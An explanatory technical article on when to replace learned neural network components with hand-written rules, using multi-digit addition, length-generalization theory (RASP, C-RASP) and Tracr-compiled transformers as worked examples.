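# Replacing learned neural network components with hand-specified mechanisms to improve out-of-distribution reliability

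## Learned parts, hand-written parts and inputs unlike the training data

A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its output depends on numbers called weights, of which there can be billions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs match a large collection of examples. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. Many AI systems contain both learned parts and written rules. Learned parts often fail on inputs unlike their training examples, so engineers sometimes replace one with a written rule, which does not depend on examples.

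A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A hand-specified mechanism is a part that follows a rule from people, or from a program people can read, and training does not change that rule. For example, a network can learn addition from examples, or people can build the rule taught in school into the system.

### Learning to add, and knowing how

To teach a network addition, a researcher generates examples such as 4821 + 377 = 5198. The network starts with random weights and produces a guess. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the guess is. The training procedure works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The procedure includes no rule about columns or carrying. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026,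 *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The finished weights may encode the carry rule, or a patchwork of special cases that gives the same answers on the examples and therefore an equally low loss.

The schoolbook addition algorithm works from right to left, one column at a time. Let a and b be the two digits in a column and c the carry from the column to its right, with c = 0 at the start. The digit to write is (a + b + c) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10. The carry to the left is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 59, the right-hand column gives 7 + 9 = 16, so the digit is 6 and the carry is 1. The next column gives 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86. The length of the numbers changes only how many times the rule is applied, so a rule that is correct for one column also works for thirty.

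### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

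Each layer does two things in turn. With h for the content of the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling, it computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

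The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors from the positions up to that point. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. Heads therefore move information between positions. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, feed-forward blocks mostly transform information and often retrieve facts.

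Suppose a transformer has to complete "4821 + 377 =", with one token per digit. For each digit of the answer, it needs the two digits in that column, which sit at different positions, and any carry from the column to the right. Attention heads can fetch the digits, and feed-forward layers can combine them. But people add from right to left, while a language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first. That digit can depend on every column, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, where a carry passes through all of them. Many experiments avoid this problem by writing numbers backwards, and *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes this reversed addition as a popular test task.

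If some of the heads and feed-forward units in such a network together handled the carrying, they would form a circuit, which is a subset of a trained network's units and connections that performs one identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues traced a circuit in small transformers that continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the final B, a head in a later layer attends to that position and raises the probability of C. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they define the graph of components, which variables they intervene on and how they measure success. Anyone who wants to replace a circuit therefore has to decide which units and connections belong to it.

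### What makes an input out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs systematically from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and then receives drawings of dogs. Other examples are record temperatures and numbers longer than those in the training data.

An input can be absent from the training data and still be in-distribution. The running example will be a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits and then given 30-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits, so almost any ten-digit sum that a user types will be absent from the training data. It is still in-distribution because it is of the same kind as the training examples. A 30-digit sum is out-of-distribution because it has columns that no training example had.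 Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drew the same line in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, which tested language models on sums of 3 to 30 digits and counted everything longer than ten digits as out-of-distribution.

Researchers call success in this situation length generalization. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, define it as the ability of a model trained on shorter sequences to maintain its performance on much longer ones. Set-ups vary. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, tests on 20 to 60 digits, and counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right and the output stops in the right place. Under such strict scoring, accuracy can fall with length even if the network is just as accurate on each digit. A network that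 got each digit right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would get about 90% of ten-digit answers fully right but only about 74% of 30-digit answers.

A network trained on sums of numbers with up to ten digits can add them perfectly and still fail on longer ones. A function that adds correctly but ignores every digit beyond the tenth agrees with true addition on every training example, and so do infinitely many other functions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point that outside the support, the region where the training inputs lie, the training data do not determine a unique correct output. What the network does there depends on its architecture and how it was trained, and some training methods do extend learned addition far beyond the initial training lengths. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length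 Generalization Challenges* (2025), for example, the model trains in repeated rounds on its own answers to slightly longer sums.

The carry algorithm has no such gap, as long as the rule stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the concept the model learned no longer fits, for instance because new classes have appeared. Longer numbers are a covariate shift. If users switched to base sixteen without notice, however, the right answer to 15 + 27 would be 3C, and the decimal algorithm would still return 42. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) raise the research question of how far the benefit of written rules depends on those rules remaining valid in the new setting.

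### Accuracy, reliability and predictability

Three properties of a system are easy to confuse. Average accuracy is the share of right answers on a test. Reliability under shift is how well the system performs when the inputs don't resemble the training data. Predictability means that someone can know in advance where the system will be right.

Two hypothetical networks take a test of 95 short sums and 5 long ones. The first gets every short sum right and every long one wrong. The second gets 5% of its answers wrong at random, whatever the length. Both average 95% accuracy. On long sums alone, the first scores zero and the second still averages 95%, so the second is far more reliable under shift. But users can tell exactly which of the first network's answers to trust by counting digits, and they have no way to tell with the second.

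In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of average success rates for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. An average success rate doesn't distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure. They use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. A hand-written adder needs no confidence score, because its code shows the range of inputs it handles. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists consistency, meaning whether the same task gives the same outcome on repeated runs. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same sum.

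Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, argue that a weaker AI system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because an organisation can hand the difficult cases to people and need not check everything. They compare AI systems to a high jumper. Knowing that the athlete clears every bar up to two metres and none above it is more useful than knowing that 85% of past attempts succeeded. The argument assumes that someone can tell how difficult a case is before the system attempts it. This is trivial for sums, but for photographs or legal questions it may be as hard as the task itself. Theory gives little help. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that predictions about deep learning typically hold only in settings close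 to those that produced them.

### The pieces of a swap

A hand-written adder is predictable, but it accepts only numbers, and people write sentences, such as "The train left with 1,204 passengers and 387 more got on at the next stop. How many are on board?" A system needs four pieces to answer this question with an adder.

- The mechanism is the adder itself.
- The interface turns raw input or internal activations into the arguments that the mechanism needs, here 1204 and 387, and turns the result, 1591, back into output.
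- The router decides, for each input, whether the mechanism or the learned part answers.
- The learned remainder is everything that training still controls, often including the interface and the router.

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) describe an early design of this kind from AI21 Labs. A router sends each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a currency converter, and requests that fit no module go to a general language model. For arithmetic, the language model only extracts the numbers and the operation. They treat the need for this extraction as the drawback of the design, because everyday language can express arithmetic indirectly in many ways. For example, "I lost one ball" and "one ball was taken from me" both call for a subtraction, but recognizing this takes some knowledge of the world.

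A little algebra shows where errors can enter. Let p be the share of inputs that the router sends to the mechanism, q the probability that the interface handles such an input correctly, and a the accuracy of the learned part on the other inputs. If the mechanism is exact, and leaving aside mistakes that cancel out, the accuracy of the whole system is

p × q + (1 − p) × a.

Because the mechanism makes no errors, it contributes a factor of 1 to the formula, and on the inputs it handles, the system is as good as its interface. When users phrase their questions in unfamiliar ways, q can fall even though the adder works as before, so part of the OOD problem has moved from doing the arithmetic to reading the question. Coverage, the share of inputs to which the mechanism applies, also limits the system. For example, a calculator has high coverage on invoices but almost none on poems.

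An interface can also pass on plausible symbols that have the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues stress that symbols must have compatible meanings in the learned part and the written specification, and that a correct final answer does not prove they do.

### Copying the learned part or correcting it

Suppose the network in the running example loses track of carries after the tenth column, and an engineer wants to replace the circuit responsible with a readable mechanism. A reproducing replacement is meant to do exactly what the circuit does, so it has to lose the same carries. An idealizing replacement follows the rule that the circuit only approximates, which here is the carry algorithm.

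Researchers reproduce a learned component to understand it, which is a different purpose from replacing it to improve reliability. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a "replacement model" that substitutes more interpretable units for the feed-forward blocks of a language model. For a given prompt, they add error terms so that the outputs match the original exactly. The substitute units are trained, so this is faithful copying without a hand-specified mechanism. They also warn that an exact match on one prompt does not guarantee the same inner workings, and that the copy and the original can behave differently when perturbed.

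Idealization is meant to change a network's behaviour. *Reverse engineering using interpretability*, an informal proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests rebuilding a network piece by piece from descriptions of its parts, leaving some pieces as they are, and "correcting parts of the model's reasoning that will generalize badly". This requires knowing what the correct reasoning would be, and although everyone knows this for addition, nobody can write down the rule for judging whether a remark is sarcastic.

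Tests on familiar inputs may not show whether a replacement reproduces the learned part or idealizes it. If a network adds perfectly up to ten digits, a faithful copy and the carry algorithm give the same answers in that range and differ only on longer sums. On those sums, a reproducing replacement should match any errors the original makes, while an idealizing one should correct them. Correcting them can still do damage inside a larger network, since later layers may have adapted during training to the errors of the part that was replaced.

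### Where the mechanism can go

Engineers can write a mechanism directly into the weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) did this for an image network, using hand-made artificial neurons to reimplement a learned curve detector. In a compiled transformer, a program computes all the weights from source code, without training. A mechanism is hardest to connect when it sits inside an otherwise learned network. If it performs addition, for example, the numbers to be added exist only as patterns in the residual stream, and the mechanism has to return the result in a form that later layers can use.

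A mechanism can also run beside the learned weights as a separate module. Weng and colleagues attach small compiled networks to a language model, and each output token comes from either the model or one of these modules. In their example, the language model's answer to 364425 − 216582 is off by a thousand, and the subtraction module supplies the correct digits.

The mechanism can also be a program outside the network, such as a calculator that a language model calls by writing a request as text. Such a program can itself be derived from a trained network. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a method called MIPS that trains a small network on a task, simplifies the network and rewrites the algorithm it has learned as Python code.

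The last possibility is to put learned parts inside a hand-written frame. An engineer could write the loop over the columns of a sum by hand and let a network do only the single-column step. That step has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs (two digits and a carry), so training can include all of them, and a 30-digit sum then contains no step that the network hasn't seen. The frame can instead check the learned system's output. Marra and colleagues describe "shields", hand-written layers that compare a learned system's proposed actions with a formal specification and block or repair those that violate it. A shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. For example, a rule against driving into pedestrians protects only the pedestrians that the vision system has detected.

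## What theory says about when an exact rule beats a fitted one

Whether a learned component is worth replacing depends on how it would handle unfamiliar inputs. Proofs about how simple networks behave far from their training data support using written rules instead. Other theorems support keeping the learned component in some cases, because they show that transformers, under idealized training, learn some rules in a form that works for inputs of any length.

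### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks contain ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so a network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums is piecewise linear. If the network has one input and one output, its graph is a chain of straight segments, and training can only move the corners and change the slopes. The graph continues in a straight line forever after the last corner.

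Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between 0 and 4 and fits it with chords that meet the curve at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4. Between neighbouring points a and b, the chord lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest in the middle, where it equals (b − a)²/4, so the error between 0 and 4 is at most 0.5²/4 = 0.0625. The last chord runs from (3.5, 12.25) to (4, 16) and has a slope of 7.5. Extended to x = 10, it gives 16 + 7.5 × 6 = 61 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 736 instead of 10,000.

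More examples from the same range barely improve predictions outside it. With chords of width 0.01, the largest error between 0 and 4 falls by a factor of 2,500, to 0.000025, but the prediction at x = 10 only rises from 61 to about 64. Narrower chords can't raise it past 64, because the last chord approaches the tangent to the curve at x = 4.

Trained ReLU networks tend to become linear far from their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks that are infinitely wide, start from random weights and train in infinitely small steps. As an input tv moves away from the origin along any direction v, the slope of the network's output along that direction approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths, the output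 became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The networks did extrapolate linear functions when the training examples covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied in training or some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues also found that partly hand-written designs can help. A shortest-path algorithm repeatedly adds distances and takes the smallest total. A learned part can extrapolate the addition, which is linear, but not the choice of the smallest total, which is nonlinear. Networks with the right nonlinear step built in predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths that were absent from training.

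In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) claim linear extrapolation only for networks whose output has no upper or lower limit. They cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the outputs of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the single answer that best fits the whole training set. Users may be slower to notice that such an answer is wrong, because it looks more plausible than an extreme one.

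### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues generalize these observations into a criterion. A system generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, meaning that their parts and operations correspond for every admissible input. A computer that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a chain of chords is not, however small its error between 0 and 4. Straight segments can represent |x| exactly, though, and a ReLU network whose training data covers the corner at zero extends |x| with almost no error.

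The criterion applies only to inference, when the system computes an answer, so the system can be trained by any method. ∂ILP, for example, adjusts continuous weights while it searches for a logic program, then discards the weights and runs the program. A program it learned from the integers 0 to 6 works on integers of any size.

Whether a rule is exact doesn't depend on whether its outputs are discrete, meaning drawn from a fixed list such as yes and no. A system that correctly multiplies and adds known probabilities may output 0.37, which is exact even though the output can take any value between 0 and 1. A fitted classifier that turns every score above 0.5 into "yes" has discrete outputs, but its boundary is still an approximation fitted to the training examples, and rounding the scores doesn't correct errors in that boundary.

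Nearly every AI system has fitted parts, so Rocha and colleagues add that a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path, and of no others. They tested this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. One group of networks was given the exact value of r and fitted the rest. Their error barely changed at angles absent from training (from 0.049 to 0.046), because the angle never reached the fitted part. At new distances their error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. In a system built around the hand-written adder, a learned interface and a learned router both lie on the inference path, so by this rule both limit the output.

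Errors can also grow along the path. Let ε be the largest error that each fitted stage adds and L the largest factor by which a stage can magnify an error it receives. The error e after stage k then satisfies

e(k) ≤ ε + L × e(k − 1).

With ε = 0.0001 and L = 2, the error after 20 stages is at most about 105. With L = 1, it is at most 0.002. Exact stages have ε = 0, so a chain of them stays exact whatever L is.

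One test in the paper uses the function sin(u), where u = x² + y². The 1,200 training points lay at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, so u ran from 1 to 4.84. The test queries lay at distances between 2.2 and 4, so u ran from 4.84 to 16. Sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so a query with u = 8 has the same answer as a point with u = 1.72, which is within the training range. Of the queries, 56.3% had such a match in the training range. In that sense the data already determined their answers, even though these queries were on average farther from the training points than the rest.

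A search over formulas found sin(x² + y²), which answered 56.3% of the queries far from the training data with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six neural networks had an error of 4.43 on the same queries, even though the sine always lies between −1 and 1. The networks did about as badly on the other 43.7% of the distant queries. A detector that abstains when an input is far from the training data rejected all the distant queries, including those the formula could answer.

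Rocha and colleagues state that the criterion is not a theorem. A system that relies on a fitted approximation would refute the criterion by exactly matching a non-piecewise-linear law under shifts chosen by an adversary.

### When the exact rule is the wrong rule

In the sine test, the training data covered only about 61% of one period, so they contained no repetition. The periodicity came from the formula, because someone had included the sine in the list of operations the search could use. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, though anyone who checked could see that it fit the training data poorly. As with sums beyond ten digits, the data alone did not rule out other functions, so they determined 56.3% of the answers only if we assume that the same law holds beyond the training range.

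This assumption can fail for real systems, and an exact rule may then do worse than a fitted one. In a vacuum, an object falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is 9.81. In air, resistance grows with the square of speed, so a skydiver's speed might level off at 55 metres per second. After 4 seconds this skydiver has fallen about 73 metres, and the formula gives 78. After 20 seconds the skydiver has fallen about 890 metres, but the formula gives 1,962. A network that fitted the first 4 seconds and continued in a straight line would predict about 610, an error roughly a quarter as large as the formula's.

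This example does not contradict the criterion, because the vacuum formula is not equivalent to a fall through air. But the criterion offers little practical help to an engineer who can't tell whether a rule still holds. Rocha and colleagues accept that an exact calculation cannot correct a wrong encoding of the problem, but they argue that a wrong rule at least fails in the same way everywhere, so people can inspect it and trace the fault. They also reply that networks depend on prior assumptions. Those assumptions lie in the architecture and the training method, where nobody can read and dispute them as they can a written rule.

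Making an error easier to find doesn't make it smaller, so that reply matters most when someone will check the rule before using it. The objection hardly matters for addition, because the carry rule is the same for numbers of any length.

Exact rules also cover fewer cases. A logic program that lacks a premise gives no answer, even where a network would have guessed correctly. Rocha and colleagues cite a study in which Li and colleagues compared two kinds of model with the same architecture on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Models that wrote a program did better on precise computation and on combinations of several concepts, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on fuzzier perceptual concepts.

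### Learned rules that extend by themselves

Training can sometimes find a rule that works far beyond its training examples. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another, for instance from 2 to 5. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. This can work because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the weights encode "keep adding one to the last number until you reach the end point", sequence length makes no difference.

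To predict which tasks work like this, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer and which people can also compile into weights. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It allows a program to compare positions and to step to the next or previous one, but not to do other arithmetic with them, such as finding the middle of the input. The resulting conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

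- One transformer can represent the correct rule for all input lengths.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues tested models on seven tasks. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a list without repeats all have short programs, and the models extended all four to longer inputs. The models failed to do so on addition, copying with repeats and parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd), which have no simple program in the usual format. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. The two copying tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat. Without repeats, the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original list and copy the one after it. In a string of a's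 and b's, each symbol occurs many times, so the model has to keep track of its position.

A change of notation can be enough for a model to add longer numbers than it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues wrote the answer backwards and put a matching letter before the digits of each column, so that the model could find a column by its letter instead of calculating its position. Most models trained on sums longer than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. With the answer in the usual order, the models also needed training on a balanced mix of carry lengths to handle long carries. In the running example, an engineer could try new notation before replacing the circuit. But 50 digits is not far beyond 40, and Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfect answers at arbitrary lengths. They also do not claim that the trained weights contain the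 program, since the conjecture is only about how the models behave.

RASP-L was too informal for proofs. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) defined a simpler language, C-RASP, in which a program can count how often something has occurred so far, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. For example, a program can check brackets by counting the opening and closing ones at each position. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. The string "())(" has equal totals but fails at the third symbol. Yang and Chiang proved that transformers can carry out any C-RASP program on inputs of any length.

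Training may not find a rule even when a transformer can represent it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, partly address this problem by analyzing an idealized learner. For each maximum length n, the learner considers all transformers that give correct answers on every input up to length n/2. It picks the simplest, or nearly the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and the learner eliminates each wrong one once it checks inputs long enough for that algorithm to make a mistake.

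Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on those 13 but not on the other four. This is strong evidence that the existence of a C-RASP program predicts whether a trained transformer will generalize to longer inputs, at least for small models and artificial tasks.

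They also proved that addition in the ordinary format lies outside the class covered by the guarantee. In a transformer of this class, the information flowing from the first half of an input of length N to the second half grows only with the logarithm of N. But to add two numbers, the second half needs every digit of the first. Matching letters avoid this limit by changing the task, though longer numbers need more letters. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers growing vocabularies, again for an idealized learner.

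### How long the training examples must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't specify the training length at which the learner becomes reliable, so an engineer who has trained on ten-digit numbers can't use it to decide whether ten digits were enough. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gave the first computable bounds on this length, for one-layer C-RASP programs and some two-layer ones, and Izzo and colleagues derived bounds for certain one- and two-layer transformers.

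*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP program, how long training examples must be to ensure generalization to longer inputs. This holds even for programs with only two layers. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any two programs agree on every input. That is impossible because C-RASP programs can encode polynomial equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. The paper does prove a bound for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. In the worst case, the required length of the training examples grows exponentially with the size of the program.

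Program size also explains a result that seemed to contradict the conjecture. Transformers fail to generalize on parity for strings with at most 50 a's, even though a C-RASP program can solve the task by listing the allowed counts (zero, two, four and so on). Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. The list for parity grows in proportion to the limit k on the number of a's, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to store the number k, which takes about log k digits, so its bound is polynomial in k. Transformers generalize to longer strings almost perfectly on this second task. Because these are upper bounds, they are consistent with the failure on parity but don't prove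 that it had to happen.

Longer training examples, when available, may help far more than additional short ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an error bound for fixed-precision transformers on random strings. The bound offers no guarantee when training strings are shorter than a threshold C. For strings of length C or more, it is inversely proportional to N × A, where N is the number of examples and A is the probability of at least C successes in K trials. K is the training length, and each trial succeeds with probability 1 divided by the number of symbols in the alphabet. With two symbols and C = 10, A is 1/1024 at length 10 and about 0.59 at length 20, so doubling the length lowers the bound as much as collecting about 600 times as many examples. An older experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, cited by Yang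 and colleagues, fits this pattern. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but training on 30 digits could carry over to 60.

Some training setups also make exact learning provable. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) split binary addition into small steps that each look at a few bits. They proved that a large enough group of infinitely wide two-layer networks learns these steps and, with high probability, adds exactly. For two 10-bit numbers this takes 40 training examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs. The proof relies on rounding after every step to remove small errors before they build up. Rounding does help here, because training covers every case a step can meet. The design resembles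 the learned single-column step inside a hand-written loop, but the input size is fixed in advance, so longer numbers need a larger network and more examples.

### A break-even condition

These results can be combined in a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not a theorem from the literature. It covers inputs that the router sends to the mechanism, and the letters have new meanings. Let p be the chance that the interface is right, m the chance that the rule fits the input, given that the interface is right, and q the accuracy of the learned part on the same inputs. If any mistake in the interface or the rule leads to a wrong answer, the mechanism is right with probability p × m. The swap therefore improves accuracy when

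p × m > q.

| Inputs | p | m | p × m | q | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | −0.5 points |
| Shifted, rule still holds | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +50 points |
| Shifted, rule no longer holds for most inputs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.4 | −13 points |

On familiar inputs, the swap makes results slightly worse because the interface fails more often than the learned part did. If all shifted inputs are like those in the second row, the swap improves overall results once they make up about 1% of all inputs. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, it helps on shifted inputs only if m is above 0.44. Tests on familiar inputs can't measure m for shifted ones, so judging whether the rule will still hold requires knowledge of the subject. Training methods that extend a learned rule to longer inputs raise q, so a replacement has to be more reliable to beat the learned part.

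The mechanism can also answer when nobody wanted it. A phone number such as 555-0142 looks like a subtraction, and a calculator would return 413. Let w be the share of calls that are unwanted and r the learned part's accuracy on those inputs, and assume that the mechanism gets all of them wrong. The average change in accuracy per call is then

(1 − w) × (p × m − q) − w × r.

With the values in the second row and r = 0.9, the swap still helps if fewer than about 36% of calls are unwanted. The margin is much smaller on familiar inputs. Even if a better interface raised p to 0.999, the swap would gain 0.4 percentage points over the learned part, and with r = 0.995, one unwanted call in 250 would cancel that gain.

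## Transformers whose weights are written by a compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a form that a machine can run. The output is usually processor instructions, but it can also be the weights of a transformer. Because the weights are not trained, the network follows the rule in the source code even on inputs that no training set would have covered. Compiled transformers therefore show whether the architecture can run an exact rule, such as the carry algorithm, and how many layers, dimensions and steps the rule needs.

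### RASP and its three operations

RASP-L, the language in the conjecture about longer inputs, is a restricted version of RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP's variables are sequences with one value per position. Two of them, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

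Elementwise operations apply a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward step does. For example, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

Select compares positions with each other. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no test, and returns a table with one row per query and one column per key. The table has a 1 wherever the test holds and a 0 elsewhere. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the keys 0, 1, 2, the queries 1, 0, 2 and the test "key is less than query". The rows are 1 0 0, then 0 0 0, then 1 1 0.

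Aggregate takes such a table and a sequence of values, and averages the values that each row selects. With the values 10, 20, 30, the table above gives 10, 0, 15. The last number is the average of 10 and 20, and the empty row gives 0. Select and aggregate together correspond to one attention head, with the table as the attention pattern.

### From source code to matrices

Tracr is a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns RASP programs into transformers. It first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. Next it translates each node into an attention head or a feed-forward block, assigns these to layers in a workable order, lays out the residual stream, and writes the matrices.

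Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream and keeps them through all layers, so no result overwrites another. A categorical variable, such as a letter, has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable has one dimension, which contains the number itself.

Tracr compiles elementwise functions of categorical variables into lookup tables in the feed-forward blocks. For example, to compute (a + b) mod 10 for two digits, a block can have 100 hidden units, one for each pair. The unit for the pair 3 and 5 computes ReLU(a₃ + b₅ − 1), where a₃ is the dimension for "a is 3" and b₅ the one for "b is 5". This equals 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. The block's second weight matrix connects that unit to the dimension for the answer 8. For functions of numerical variables, Tracr divides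 the variable's range into small intervals and assigns an output to each.

The compiler turns a select into the query and key matrices of an attention head. With one-hot encodings, the score between a query value and a key value is a single entry of the product of those two matrices, so the compiler can write a 1 there if the test holds and a 0 if it doesn't. It then multiplies all scores by 100. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the selected positions share almost all the weight equally.

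Attention weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when a row is empty. Tracr therefore puts a start token before every input and gives it a score of ½ before the multiplication. Any selected position scores higher, so the head attends to the start token only when the program selects nothing. Finally, the aggregate becomes the value and output matrices, which copy the averaged values into the dimensions of the result.

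### One program worked by hand

This program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one for each letter, one for each position and one that always contains 1. The other two start empty and will hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x", the vector at the letter a starts with a 1 in the dimensions for a, for position 1 (counting from 0) and for the constant.

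The network has two attention steps and two feed-forward steps. The first attention step adds nothing and is there only because this architecture always begins with attention. The first feed-forward step reads the dimension for x and writes a 1 into `is_x` at positions 0 and 3.

The second attention step does the rest. At position 2, the letter c, the scores are 100 for positions 0, 1 and 2, 50 for the start token and 0 for position 3. Each selected position gets the weight

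e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + 1),

which differs from 1/3 by less than 10⁻²². The values of `is_x` at the three selected positions are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The last feed-forward step adds nothing.

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Selected positions | Weight on each | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
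| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

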